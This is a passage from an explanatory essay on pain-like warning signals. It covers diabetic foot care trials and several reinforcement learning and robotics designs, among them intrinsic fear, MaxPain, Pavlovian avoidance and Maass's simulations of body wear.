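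The newest pooled evidence still favours temperature checks. *The efficacy of temperature-guided preventive care in reducing diabetic foot ulcer incidence* (2026) finds fewer ulcers overall and a longer time before they return. But its trials range from daily measurements at home to monthly checks in a clinic, and several had fewer than 100 patients, so it is hard to tell which part of the routine accounts for the reduction in ulcers.

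Inspecting the feet without a thermometer may also prevent a lot of harm. HRSA, a US federal health agency, advises people with leprosy to look at and touch their feet every day, because an ulcer on a numb sole won't cause the pain that would send them to a clinic. Brand describes a diabetes clinic whose doctors often learned of a foot problem only after a surgeon had amputated. The clinic hired a podiatrist and started asking every patient to take off their shoes and socks, and it soon halved its amputation rate. There was no control group, but the story suggests that some patients were losing limbs because nobody had looked at their feet.

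### When does a painless warning work?

The insole trial is evidence against Brand's strongest conclusion. Its alerts were painless, and wearers had fewer ulcers even though they could ignore the alerts or take the system off. The trial was too small to show how large the benefit is, but it suggests that a warning system can work without forcing people to respond.

The insole's alerts were also much easier to follow than the warnings from Brand's glove. Someone alerted while standing can shift their weight and carry on, whereas Charles would have had to leave his motorcycle unrepaired to heed the glove. Resting a hot foot falls in between, since it means walking less for days. Lavery's patients responded unevenly, as one would expect when a warning is inconvenient to follow.

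A warning is also more helpful if it makes clear what to do. The thermometer identifies a spot on one foot, and the patient knows to rest that foot and call a nurse. Brand's coil shocked the armpit when the hand was in danger. Patients could work out the connection, but the shock didn't feel like an injury to the hand, and Brand thought this was why they resented it.

Willingness to heed warnings probably doesn't by itself explain why the insole trial's results differed from Brand's. The people in the trial may have been unusually willing, because they had all had an ulcer before and knew the harm that ignoring their feet could do, and they had agreed to take part in a long study. But Brand's patients were also volunteers, and Charles was among the most conscientious of them.

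Neither group can show how a person born without pain would respond to an alert. People who lose feeling to leprosy or diabetes usually do so after years of normal sensation, so they already know what a blister or a burn means, and an alert could remind them of something they once felt. Someone born without pain, or a robot with no aversive signal, would have to learn what the alert was for.

None of these trials put people in Charles's position, with a strong reason to finish the job despite an alarm. The insole trials show that people will accept a painless warning when complying is easy. It is much less certain how they behave when complying is hard, and the evidence on removable casts is not encouraging.

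### Casts that patients cannot take off

Once an ulcer has formed, the patient has to keep pressure off it almost constantly until it heals. Doctors can relieve the pressure with a plaster cast or a removable walker, which is a rigid boot. The two work about equally well while the patient is wearing them. But removable devices heal far fewer ulcers, and *The Validity and Reliability of Self-Reported Adherence to Using Offloading Treatment* attributes this to how people use them. International guidelines therefore recommend non-removable devices first.

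Armstrong and colleagues (2001) compared casts with removable walkers and special shoes in a randomised trial. According to *Global Research Trends and Healthcare Innovations in Plantar Pressure Management*, the casts healed the largest share of ulcers, mainly because patients could not stop offloading, and an uncomplicated ulcer typically heals in a cast in six to eight weeks. Brand saw similar results at Carville, where ulcers that had lasted for years often healed within six weeks in plaster.

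*Rehabilitation for people wearing offloading devices for diabetes-related foot ulcers* reports a later trial of 49 patients that also measured how much they walked. After 12 weeks, ulcers had healed in 16 of the 23 patients with a cast they could not remove, compared with 10 of the 26 with a removable walker. After four weeks, the patients in casts were taking about 3,000 steps a day and the others about 5,900. Both differences were of borderline statistical significance. If they are real, the cast may have helped both by staying on and by making people walk less.

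Researchers are less sure how often people take removable devices off. In *Development and Validation of an Algorithm to Objectively Quantify Adherence*, Yalla, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) describe adherence as often poor but warn that earlier methods of measuring it had serious flaws. They put motion sensors on the walker, the other shoe and the thigh to detect when someone was standing or walking without the walker. So far they have tried this only on 30 healthy adults.

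Some engineers have tried to get patients to wear removable boots more consistently. *Data-driven digital health technologies in the remote clinical care* describes the SmartBoot, which alerts patients and informs their clinic when they aren't wearing it as prescribed, though patients can still take it off. Park and colleagues tested it on only 14 people, too few to show whether it heals more ulcers.

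Like the night guard for children who bite themselves, a cast doesn't rely on the patient's attention. But doctors apply it to a wound they already know about, and they need particular skills to fit it safely. Many patients also dislike having to wear a device when they aren't on their feet. Few people would accept a cast for life to prevent an ulcer that might never develop, and a cast on the hand would keep them from doing much work with it.

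Insoles and casts therefore serve different purposes. An insole can protect someone through months of ordinary life if they wear it and respond to its warnings, while a cast protects one injury for a few weeks whether or not they cooperate. Brand used casts to heal his patients' ulcers, then gave them special shoes and taught them to care for their feet. He writes that with both, the ulcers tended not to come back.

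## How does an aversive signal work inside a learning agent?

Brand's glove could shock Charles but could not reduce how much he cared about the bolt. The designer of an artificial agent, by contrast, can put harm directly into the numbers the agent learns from. The simplest designs subtract harm from the reward and keep no other record of it. More elaborate designs predict danger separately or give punishment its own set of values, and some robots pull away without learning anything. Keeping harm separate from reward makes it harder for the agent to forget or outweigh, but it can also stop the agent from ever trying something that is worth a little harm.

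### A penalty in the reward

Choosing how large a penalty should be is harder than it sounds. *ROSARL* (2023) describes a grid in which an agent gains 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.1 for every step, to encourage short routes. If the goal is 30 steps away, walking to it scores 1 − 3 = −2 points. If lava ends the attempt with a loss of 1 point, stepping straight into it scores better. The agent in *ROSARL* therefore estimates, as it learns, how large the penalty for lava needs to be.

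A learning agent can stop avoiding a danger even when the penalty for it is large. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and trains on a store of past experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a danger, safe experience gradually replaces the old accidents in the store. The estimates for dangerous states then drift until the agent has another accident. A self-driving car with this flaw would keep avoiding pedestrians only if it occasionally hit one.

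### Predicting danger: intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues propose a remedy called *intrinsic fear*, which adds a second network to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. A person has to specify which events count as catastrophes. After each catastrophe, the software stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that attempt as safe. The second network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. Catastrophes are rare enough for the software to keep every dangerous state, so safe states cannot displace them.

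The DQN then learns towards this target, leaving out discounting:

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

F(s′) is the predicted probability of catastrophe in the new state, and λ is a *fear factor* that scales the penalty for that probability. If λ is 0.5 and a state carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, the agent loses 0.2 points for entering it, even if no catastrophe follows. This penalty is separate from the one for the catastrophe itself.

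In one test, an agent on a simulated hill earned more the higher it climbed, but fell off if it went too far. An ordinary DQN learned to stop in time but later went back to always climbing. With intrinsic fear, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs.

A second test, balancing a pole on a moving cart, showed how early the warning has to come. With a short fear radius, some agents kept the pole up for millions of steps while others kept dropping it. In the bad runs, the predicted danger rose only five moves before the fall, when it was too late to recover. When Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20 steps, the agents did far better than plain DQNs. Simply replaying past accidents more often didn't help, so the agent needed a signal in the states that led up to them.

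The results on Atari video games were more mixed. Each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear lost fewer lives and scored more points. In Seaquest, they scored more points but lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agents learned to give up lives for points. Agents can make this trade because the predicted risk of catastrophe, though learned separately, is combined with the reward in a single sum.

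They also prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of the fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the danger predictor is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger, the average loss per step is at most λε. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, that is 0.005. The guarantee weakens as the fear gets stronger. On the hill, they set λ to 40, which would allow a loss of 0.4 out of a possible 1 at the same ε.

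### Pain as a belief

*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) also subtracts a prediction from the reward, but this prediction is about the agent's own condition. At each step, the software computes a "happiness" score from the reward, in some versions by comparing the reward with earlier expectations. A score below zero counts as a noxious sign, and any other score as a harmless one. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen condition from visible signs, then estimates the probability that the agent is "in pain". With the settings for normal pain, this probability starts at 22%. One noxious sign raises it to 70%, and a harmless sign on the next step lowers it to 8%.

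The agents searched for food in a grid of 49 squares. In one test, the food moved every 1,250 steps. Agents that learned only from finding food spent an average of 1,587 of their 5,000 steps at the food. Adding the pain signal raised this to 3,102, and a version meant to mimic chronic pain reached 4,143.

The settings suggest that pain acted as a constant penalty. When happiness depends only on food, it never falls below zero, so these agents never registered a noxious sign. Their estimated probability of pain still settled at about 5%, which amounted to a small penalty on every step. In the chronic version, neither noxious nor harmless signs carry any information about whether the agent is in pain, so the estimate stays at 78%. A constant penalty probably helps by making familiar squares look worse than untried ones, which makes the agent explore more but not more carefully. The grid also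 contained no hazards, so the experiment is not evidence that an aversive signal prevents harm.

### Separate values for reward and punishment

MaxPain, an algorithm from Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, does not add reward and punishment together. It splits each outcome into a positive part, r⁺, and a negative part, r⁻, and learns separate action values from each. The two sets of values move towards these targets:

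Q⁺: r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′)

Q⁻: r⁻ + γ min Q⁻(s′, a′)

The first is the ordinary rule, which sets a state's value by the best action available there, while the punishment rule uses the worst action.

The worst-case rule lets a warning spread back to earlier moves. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 points for bumping into a wall. From the square beside the wall, it can always move in some other direction, so a rule that looked only at the best next action would give every move before the bump a punishment value of zero. With the worst-case rule and a discount of 0.9, moving into the square beside the wall gets a value of −0.09, and the move before that gets −0.081. In *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, Wang and Uchibe (2024) found that punishment spread properly in two small simulated worlds only when the rule leaned towards the worst action. The drawback is that the rule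 makes a narrow corridor look dangerous even if the robot could drive along it without touching the sides.

The later version by Wang and Uchibe reverses the punishment values, because a robot that followed them directly would seek out pain. The reversal makes the most punishing actions the least likely, and the method then mixes the resulting policy with the reward-seeking one. If the reward-seeking policy would take a shortcut 80% of the time, the punishment-avoiding policy would take it 10%, and both have equal weight, the robot takes it 45% of the time.

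Elfwing and Seymour found that MaxPain made early exploration much safer in a grid world and in a version of mountain car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. But the better a robot avoids walls, the fewer collisions it has to keep learning from. Wang and Uchibe therefore store experiences relevant to punishment separately, so that they aren't lost among the successes.

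MaxPain combines its reward-seeking and pain-avoiding sides only when the robot picks an action. In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) also let each side influence what the other learns. For example, the reward-seeking policy is penalised for straying from the pain-avoiding one. They tested this on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, which earned 5 points for reaching the goal of a maze and lost 0.5 for each collision. A standard DQN took the longest routes and collided most. The version with separate values reduced collisions quickly, but its collision rate varied a lot in the most complex maze. The linked version learned slightly more slowly at first and then collided at a steadier rate. Wang and Uchibe tuned the linked version's settings for this study but took the other methods' settings from earlier work, which may have favoured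 the linked version.

### Pavlovian avoidance: fear that rises with surprise

All these designs leave open how much weight the aversive signal should have. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* proposes changing the weight as the agent learns. Its model combines two learning systems that psychologists distinguish in animals. The *instrumental* system learns from the consequences of actions. The *Pavlovian* system learns which situations predict pain and triggers a fixed defensive response, such as pulling away, whether or not that response is useful.

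The instrumental system works like an ordinary agent. It learns Q(s, a) from rewards and punishments added together, and its prediction error is

δ = R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The Pavlovian system ignores rewards. It learns V_p(s), the total pain to expect from state s onwards, using only the size of each punishment, p:

V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α [ p + γV_p(s′) − V_p(s) ]

A weight ω, between 0 and 1, combines the two into a score for each action:

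- for withdrawal: (1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω V_p(s)
- for any other action: (1 − ω) Q(s, a)

The agent picks actions with higher scores more often. Expected pain therefore makes withdrawal more attractive without altering the instrumental values directly.

The weight depends on how surprising recent outcomes have been. The software keeps a running average, Ω, of the absolute size of the prediction errors, multiplies it by a constant κ, and caps the result at 1:

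Ω ← (1 − α_Ω α) Ω + α_Ω α |δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

The study used α = 0.1, α_Ω = 0.6, κ = 6.5 and γ = 0.99 for its main grid world. Suppose an agent with these settings starts in a state where it values going forward at 0.50 and withdrawing at 0.30. It goes forward and lands on a painful square, losing 0.1 points. The best action from there has a value of 0.20, and the expected pain there is 0.30. The prediction error is −0.1 + 0.99 × 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.402, and one update changes the numbers for the original state as follows.

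| Quantity | Before | After | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of going forward, Q | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 + 0.1 × (−0.402) |
| Expected pain, V_p | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.99 × 0.30 − 0.20) |
| Average surprise, Ω | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.94 × 0.050 + 0.06 × 0.402 |
| Weight of fear, ω | 0.33 | 0.46 | 6.5 × 0.071 |
| Score for going forward | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.54 × 0.46 |
| Score for withdrawing | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.54 × 0.30 + 0.46 × 0.22 |

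Going forward had a clear lead, but withdrawal is now narrowly ahead because ω increased. If ω had stayed at 0.33, going forward would still have led by 0.31 to 0.27. ω falls again once outcomes become predictable. At ω = 0.1, with the other values unchanged, going forward would lead by 0.41 to 0.29.

Pleasant surprises raise ω too, because the rule uses absolute errors. In an agent whose estimates are all zero, the first painful square raises ω to only 0.04, while the first arrival at a goal worth 1 point raises it to 0.39. The average also starts at zero in the grid worlds, so fear has no weight on the first step, when the agent has the least experience.

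### What the grid worlds showed

The simulated agent had to cross a grid to a goal worth 1 point, avoiding squares that subtracted 0.1. One move in ten went sideways at random. The researchers averaged ten runs of 1,000 episodes each, using total pain to measure safety and total steps to measure efficiency.

With a fixed ω of 0.1, the agent accumulated less pain than one without the Pavlovian system. Raising ω to 0.5 reduced pain further, but the agent needed more steps to reach the goal. At 0.9, it did badly on both measures. An episode ended only when the agent reached the goal, and fear kept it away for so long that it accumulated more pain.

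The flexible version was almost as safe as the one fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its ω declined over the episodes but settled at 0.42. The random sideways moves kept producing surprises, and the rule cannot distinguish these from surprises that learning could remove.

Two features of the experiment helped the flexible agent. First, the researchers searched for the values of κ and α_Ω that best balanced safety and efficiency in each grid, and they claim only that such values exist. Second, the agent began with a suitable direction of withdrawal for every square, which it had learned in the same grid during an earlier round of training with punishments and no rewards. The researchers treat this earlier training as a stand-in for evolution, which is reasonable for an animal. A robot would have to get that knowledge somehow, and the pain totals cover only the 1,000 episodes after the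 earlier training.

It is also unclear whether a separate fear system is necessary. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* concedes that an instrumental system more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly. The main argument for a separate system is that a large reward cannot erase its record of pain.

### Do people adjust their fear in this way?

The same researchers tested the idea on 28 healthy adults in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and turned one of four colours. The participant had a couple of seconds to touch it or pull back, and might then receive a painful electric shock. Touching was the right response for one colour, and pulling back was right for another. For these two colours, the right response led to a shock 20% of the time and the wrong one 80%. For the other two, participants got a shock half the time whatever they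 did. Halfway through the experiment, the shocks for those colours became controllable too.

Participants received 89 shocks on average. They would have received about 120 by guessing, and about 66 even if they had known all the right responses from the start. So they learned the task reasonably well, but direct measures of their choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect of fear.

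The evidence comes from fitting models to people's behavior. A model with a flexible ω predicted their choices better than one with a fixed ω, and also did better when the researchers included reaction times. The largest improvement in fit, though, came from adding a general tendency to approach or withdraw, which for most people was a tendency to touch the jellyfish.

The jellyfish only ever became more predictable, so a fear bias that simply faded with time might have fitted about as well. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter test would include jellyfish that become less predictable.

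### When fear blocks a better route

A record of pain that reward cannot erase can steer an agent away from the better option, as the researchers showed in a T-shaped maze. The left arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the right arm to a reward of 1, but even the safest path on the right brought at least 0.5 in pain. After discounting, the right arm was still slightly better. An agent without the Pavlovian system chose the two arms about equally often. With higher fixed values of ω, agents went right less often, and the value of the large reward no longer spread back along the path that led to it, so they had little chance to learn that the right arm was better.

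This might be what a designer wants if the pain stands for permanent damage, but it is a mistake if the pain is harmless. In another maze, with three routes that varied in painfulness, more fear made the agent safer until ω reached 0.7. Above that value, agents tried to stay on pain-free squares while they looked for the goal, and the extra wandering could expose them to more pain.

People also avoid things for longer than they need to. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*, participants could gain rewards by approaching a cue they had learned to fear. Nothing unpleasant happened in any of the 324 trials, but many participants gave up rewards to avoid the cue. They avoided it less when the rewards were high and as the task went on, but strong avoidance persisted to the end. Their mouse movements showed that the feared cue affected decisions sooner and more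 strongly than the reward did.

In their work on the Pavlovian model, Seymour and his colleagues suggest that anxiety and chronic pain may involve a failure to turn fear down once the world has become predictable. On this view, treatment should help patients distinguish what they can control from what they cannot, rather than try to reduce fear in general. A flexible ω gives an artificial agent a similar way out of persistent avoidance. If the agent stays on familiar ground, its surprises become smaller, ω falls, and it may eventually try the painful route again. But the agent still has to go and check whether the route has become safe, because a low ω doesn't show that it has.

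### Damage sensors as observations

An agent can also receive a damage signal as an observation, with no change to its reward. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) did this in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, using a simulated robot arm with a shoulder and an elbow joint that learned to bring its hand within 10 mm of a target. Each joint had a sensor that became active in the outermost 10% of the joint's range and peaked at the mechanical limit. In one version, the neural network received the sensor readings along with the joint angles and the target's position. In another, the software turned the readings into a punishment and subtracted it from the reward.

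Observing the signal made learning more reliable. The arm reached more accurately, used fewer movements and spent less effort near its limits. Punishment worsened the results on every measure the researchers considered relevant.

Their follow-up, *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning* (2017), tested four ways of making the signal grow as a joint approached its limit. With a linear increase, networks that observed the signal missed each target by an average of 47 mm, compared with 74 mm for networks that received it as punishment. These averages cover 32 networks with different settings. The best network of each kind missed by about 15 mm, so observing the signal seems to have made good settings easier to find without improving the best network much. With one of the four signals, punishment did slightly better on average.

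The sensor readings show which joint is near a limit and at which end of its range, but a punishment is a single number and can show neither. The learning algorithm may also have made punishment less effective. It changed the policy only after an outcome that was better than expected, so a punishment never directly made a bad movement less likely. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues also describe an earlier reaching experiment by Tamosiunaite and colleagues in which punishing joint limits made learning faster.

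An observation protects the agent only if avoiding damage also helps with the task. An arm stuck at a joint limit reaches badly, so the reward already favoured moving away from the limit. If the best route to a target had required straining a joint, the sensor alone would have given the network no incentive to avoid the strain. The boy who sat on the radiator was in a similar position.

### Reflexes in robots

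Until at least 2017, according to Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, roboticists used damage signals mostly to trigger preprogrammed movements. In one system by Matsunaga and colleagues, a robot that hits an obstacle moves away and avoids that location for a while. The software simulates pain as a weight on a spring. The collision sets the weight moving, and the robot stops avoiding the location when the motion dies down.

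Kuehn and Haddadin built a more graded reflex around a fingertip-shaped touch sensor. The software classes each contact as painless, light, moderate or severe. Depending on the class, it pulls the arm back, changes joint stiffness and restricts movement for a set time. Other researchers have programmed humanoid robots to protect the head and torso when they fall, and the fall controller by Meng and colleagues is similar.

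A reflex doesn't change the policy, so a robot whose route passes through a table will keep hitting it. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest using the same signals to improve the programmed responses through learning, but that would bring back the problem of how the robot gets the experience it learns from.

### Learning before the first injury

Wang and Uchibe accept that their agents have to suffer some harm to learn. They describe constraint methods as focused on preventing failures, and their own as focused on learning from them. Intrinsic fear learns more from each accident, since one dropped pole provides up to 20 examples of dangerous states. But its danger predictor has no such examples until the pole has dropped. Needing a failure first may be tolerable in a simulator but ruinous for a robot with only one body.

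Animals avoid part of the problem because they inherit a wariness of unfamiliar things. The Pavlovian study cites research on mice in which one brain region appears to give such things a negative value from the start. An engineer could similarly set an agent's initial values low. This is the opposite of R-max's optimism about untried actions and has the opposite drawback, since an agent that expects everything new to be bad may never find out what is useful.

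A robot can also learn what normal operation feels like. In his thesis, Mahajan describes robots that repeat the same movements and build a model of the sensations that should accompany them. A large deviation then indicates a fault, even one the robot has never had before. Such a robot doesn't need examples of damage, but it usually detects a problem only after it has begun.

An agent can also learn from imagined accidents. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy and colleagues first train a model of how the world responds to actions, using existing experience. They use this model to generate sequences of behaviour, choosing those whose ratings would be most informative. A person rates the sequences, and a neural network learns to predict the ratings. The agent then starts acting with an estimate of which states are bad, although it has not visited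 them.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simple navigation task and a car-racing video game, using software in place of human raters. The network learned to recognise unsafe states before the agent had acted in the environment. How well the method would work in a kitchen depends on the model that generates the sequences. If its training data contain nothing about electrical outlets, the model is unlikely to produce a realistic electrocution for people to rate.

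## What does felt damage teach an agent that has only one body?

Most of the agents described so far learned over thousands of attempts, and the simulator gave them an undamaged body each time. In *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, Wolfgang Maass of Saarland University asks how useful a pain-like signal is to an agent that has only one body for its whole working life. His main example is a simulated floor layer whose knees wear out from kneeling.

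### A body that wears out once

Any training ends before the agent starts work, and nothing changes its policy afterwards. It can still keep a record of what it has felt. Its body wears according to this rule:

M ← M − d(a, M) / κ

M is the body's condition, d is the wear that work a causes in a body in that condition, and κ is the body's resistance to wear. A body with κ = 2 wears half as fast as one with κ = 1. Cartilage repairs itself a little, but most of the loss is permanent.

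The agent observes neither M nor κ, and it cannot learn κ safely. Two bodies doing the same work can be told apart only after one has worn more than the other, so by the time an agent knows how fragile its body is, it has already worn some of it away.

When Maass tried to predict an agent's resistance, κ, from everything it observed, he could explain at most 4% of the variation at any age between 20 and 40. That result depends on the sensor being crude. Without noise or individual differences in sensitivity, the signal alone explained 63% to 75% of the variation, so a robot with precise wear sensors might be able to estimate its own resistance.

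The floor layer gets a separate signal for each kind of work it does. The signal grows with the load on the knee and any existing damage, and it stops when the agent moves to other work.

### Why untried work looks free

Each year the agent divides its time among eight kinds of work. It chooses the share a of each kind j so as to

maximise Σ aⱼŷⱼ, subject to Σ aⱼĉⱼ ≤ τ

Here ŷ is the output the agent expects from that work, ĉ is the felt cost it has recorded, and τ is a ceiling on total felt cost. Maass derived the ceiling from laboratory measurements of the pressure at which cartilage starts to fail. The rule resembles a safety budget, except that the cost comes from the agent's own body rather than a designer's cost function. The agent must also produce at least half of a healthy worker's output, or it loses the trade.

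The agent updates its estimates only for work it has just done. Any work it has never tried has a felt cost of zero.

A simplified case shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the agent does only one kind of work each year and the ceiling is 0.60. The outputs below are Maass's, and the felt costs are his knee loads divided by 100.

| Work | Output | Felt cost, once tried |
|---|---|---|
| Laying floors | 100 | 0.90 |
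| Laying carpet | 90 | 0.75 |
| Laying screed, the layer under a floor | 75 | 0.55 |

In the first year the recorded damage for every job is zero, so the agent lays floors and feels damage of 0.90. That is above the ceiling, so in the second year it switches to carpet, the best-paid work it hasn't tried, and feels damage of 0.75.

An agent that remembers only the previous year has now lost its record of what laying floors cost. In the third year it goes back to floors, and it alternates between the two for the rest of its career. An agent with a full memory rules out both and tries screed. At 0.55 it is under the ceiling, so it stays. (An agent that doesn't even keep last year's reading lays floors every year, because every cost is zero whenever it makes a choice.)

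Maass's main lemma is that when the ceiling forces the agent to change its work, it moves to the highest-reward work whose harm it doesn't know, however harmful that work is. This is the same mistake as R-max's optimism about untried actions, applied to harm instead of reward.

Screed will also eventually become unbearable, because the same work produces a stronger signal as the knee wears. The agent then has to find gentler work. Its career ends when no mix of work it can still do meets the minimum output.

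### What memory added to 2,000 working lives

Maass simulated 2,000 bodies from age 16 to at most 65, each with and without the signal. The first three rows of the table are his main comparison. The other rows show agents that used knowledge from outside their own lives.

| Agent | Works until age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| No signal, full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Signal, remembers only the last year | 56.2 | 34.3 |
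| Signal and full memory | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| No signal, spares its knees from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |
| No signal, fixed advance estimates of each job's felt cost, doubled for caution | 61.6 | 35.3 |
| No signal, trained on other bodies | 59.2 | 33.4 |
| Signal and memory, trained on other bodies | 59.9 | 32.9 |

The signal by itself added at most a year, and memory accounts for the rest of the gain. The signal's exact contribution is uncertain because the second agent often had several equally good options, and its result ranged from 55.7 to 56.2 depending on how the software broke ties.

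The agent that remembered only the last year left the heavy work and went back to it 6.6 times in an average career, while the agent with full memory never went back. In their last five working years, the first agent spent 1% of its time on the two gentlest jobs and the second spent 36%. At age 50, the agent with full memory had 16% less cartilage damage than the agent without a signal, while the agent with one year of memory had 6% less.

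With the signal and full memory, 69.3% of the bodies worked longer and none stopped earlier. The others would have worked until 65 anyway, and they lost a little because the signal moved them off well-paid work that their knees could have withstood. Of all the bodies, 23.1% produced less over their careers than they would have without the signal.

### Advance rules did at least as well

An agent that spared its knees from the first day worked almost two years longer than one that felt damage and remembered it, but it produced less. Maass doesn't accept the first agent as a fair reference, because it already knows which work is gentlest and a newcomer to the trade does not. He compares the newcomer to a patient with a Charcot joint, who keeps loading the joint because there is no warning.

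A result in his appendix is harder to set aside. An agent that felt nothing and simply assigned each job 1.25 times its normal felt load on a fresh knee produced 37.0, against 36.1 for the agent with full memory, which had the highest output in the main table. Both worked to the same age. Rough knowledge of how hard each job is on the knees therefore led to slightly more output than feeling and remembering the load over a lifetime.

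The results from agents that trained on other bodies are consistent with this. Those agents trained over about 20,000 simulated lives, and the version without a signal already worked until age 59.2. Adding the signal extended working life by only 0.65 years and reduced output by 0.54.

The signal therefore added much less to an agent that already had lessons from other bodies. Advance knowledge can also replace memory. When Maass gave untrained agents estimates of what untried work would feel like, the signal and memory together added about as much as before, but memory's share of the benefit fell from 76% with no estimates to 60% with the normal figures for a fresh knee, and to zero once the estimates were somewhat too high (by at most half). Agents that knew roughly what to expect could find gentler work using only the present signal.

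The simulated rule-followers have one advantage over people: they apply their rule every day without getting distracted or wanting to break it. Rules failed people who cannot feel pain for those reasons. But in a trade with a long history, the knowledge behind a rule comes from other workers' knee injuries, and the first robots of a new design have no predecessors to learn from.

### When is the signal worth having?

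Maass proves that in a simplified model the signal is useless unless harm meets three conditions. First, nobody can predict which danger will affect this particular body. Second, the agent loses little by avoiding the harm, because other work is nearly as good. Third, ignoring the harm leads to a large loss.

For sudden incidents, the second and third conditions combine into a simple test. After a first incident, switching to safer work pays if

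c < (p⁺ − p) L

where c is the output lost per step by switching, L is the cost of another incident, p is its probability on the safer work and p⁺ is its probability if the agent carries on. Suppose an incident costs 20 points, and carrying on raises its monthly probability from 1% to 14%. Switching is then worthwhile as long as it costs less than 2.6 points a month.

In a version of the knee simulation that added sudden tears, with pay for gentle work at its lowest and the output requirement at its highest, workers who protected their knees could no longer produce enough to keep the job. They lost the trade up to 9.9 years sooner than workers who felt nothing.

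Maass also simulated a planetary rover to see what happens when harm is predictable. The rover's wear followed directly from its load, and in 87% of runs the order in which its parts wore was fixed in the first month. The signal extended the rover's service by 195.8 months, but without the signal, a rover that was cautious from the start gained 181.2 months.

The best test of all three conditions is a simulated fleet of machines, which Maass built after writing down his prediction. Each machine can do eight kinds of work that bring about the same reward, but a hidden defect makes one kind dangerous for that machine. A first incident makes a second 14 times as likely, and a third destroys the machine. The 14-fold increase comes from field data on hard drives. After training, fleets with both signal and memory lost 15% of their machines, while fleets without the signal lost 55% and fleets without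 the memory lost 53%.

That success was fragile. Only 8 of the 18 training runs reached his target level of protection, and the typical loss was 38% with the training software's usual amount of random exploration. Every machine in the main test had a defect, but only 2% to 9% of units in the field data ever showed one. When he gave defects to 9% of the machines, most of the agent's training bodies never faced the danger, and training with the usual settings taught it almost no protection. It lost 75% of the defective machines with the signal and 76% without it.

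Agents can also remember without a separate memory component. Under a different training method, fleets without one avoided every loss because the agents could see their previous action and used it as a record of what to avoid.

In the fourth simulation, memory did harm. A care robot lifted patients until it lost its certification.

| Care robot | Months in service | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 51.5 | 36.9 |
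| No signal, cautious from the start | 167.5 | 81.6 |
| Present signal only | 323.3 | 150.8 |
| Signal and memory | 289.2 | 136.1 |

The robot had sensors in its motors and information on how much each activity loaded each motor. It could therefore predict how much damage an activity would do without trying it, so it never treated untried activities as harmless. Memory had no such mistake to correct and only made the robot more cautious. It raised the share of time the robot spent on the gentlest activity from 24% to 44%, which was more protection than the robot needed.

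The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Maass acknowledges that his floor layer, as an individual, doesn't meet the third. The knee example therefore shows how much memory can matter, but it doesn't test the theory of when a signal is worth having.

### A cap on kneeling removes the benefit

The most important limit on the floor-layer result comes from a variation that Maass reports but doesn't adopt. Real floor layers kneel for a measured average of 41% of the day, which his simulation uses as a minimum because the trade requires that much. When he also made it a maximum, as a work rule might, the signal and memory shortened careers by an average of 1.02 years, and 43.6% of bodies lost working time. Presumably the cap already prevented most of the avoidable wear, so further caution mainly reduced output.

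Maass leaves out the cap because pain may be what keeps real floor layers from kneeling for more than 41% of the day. An agent given that limit but no signal would benefit from other people's pain. This is a good objection if the question is what pain contributes to a body on its own. But an engineer protecting a robot has no reason to refuse that benefit, and Maass himself concludes that a body model is unnecessary where a work rule caps exposure.

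The simulated day was also harder on the knees than a real one. The agent without a signal spent 61.8% of its day on its knees and the agent with full memory 49.6%, so the signal had more damage to prevent than it would have in practice. The severity of the damage is also uncertain. Maass chose it by comparison with Swedish pension records, in which 18.5% of construction workers left on a disability pension. At that setting, 43.5% of the agents had to leave the trade even with the signal and memory. At the mildest setting he tried, the signal added only about a year and a half and reduced output.

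Two details are reasons not to treat the numbers as precise. When Maass removed every form of memory from trained knee agents, their careers got slightly longer, from 46.3 years to 46.9. He suspects that having fewer inputs made learning easier. He also notes that the effect grew each time he fixed a software error, and that biased debugging would produce the same pattern.

Evidence from human joints is suggestive at best. *Observed efficacy and clinically important improvements in participants with osteoarthritis* reports a 56-week trial of tanezumab, an injected painkiller, in people with worn hips or knees. Joint problems were more common with tanezumab than with ordinary anti-inflammatory drugs, and more common at higher doses. Patients in less pain may have overloaded their joints, but the drug could also have damaged them in some other way.

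### What pain does while an injury heals

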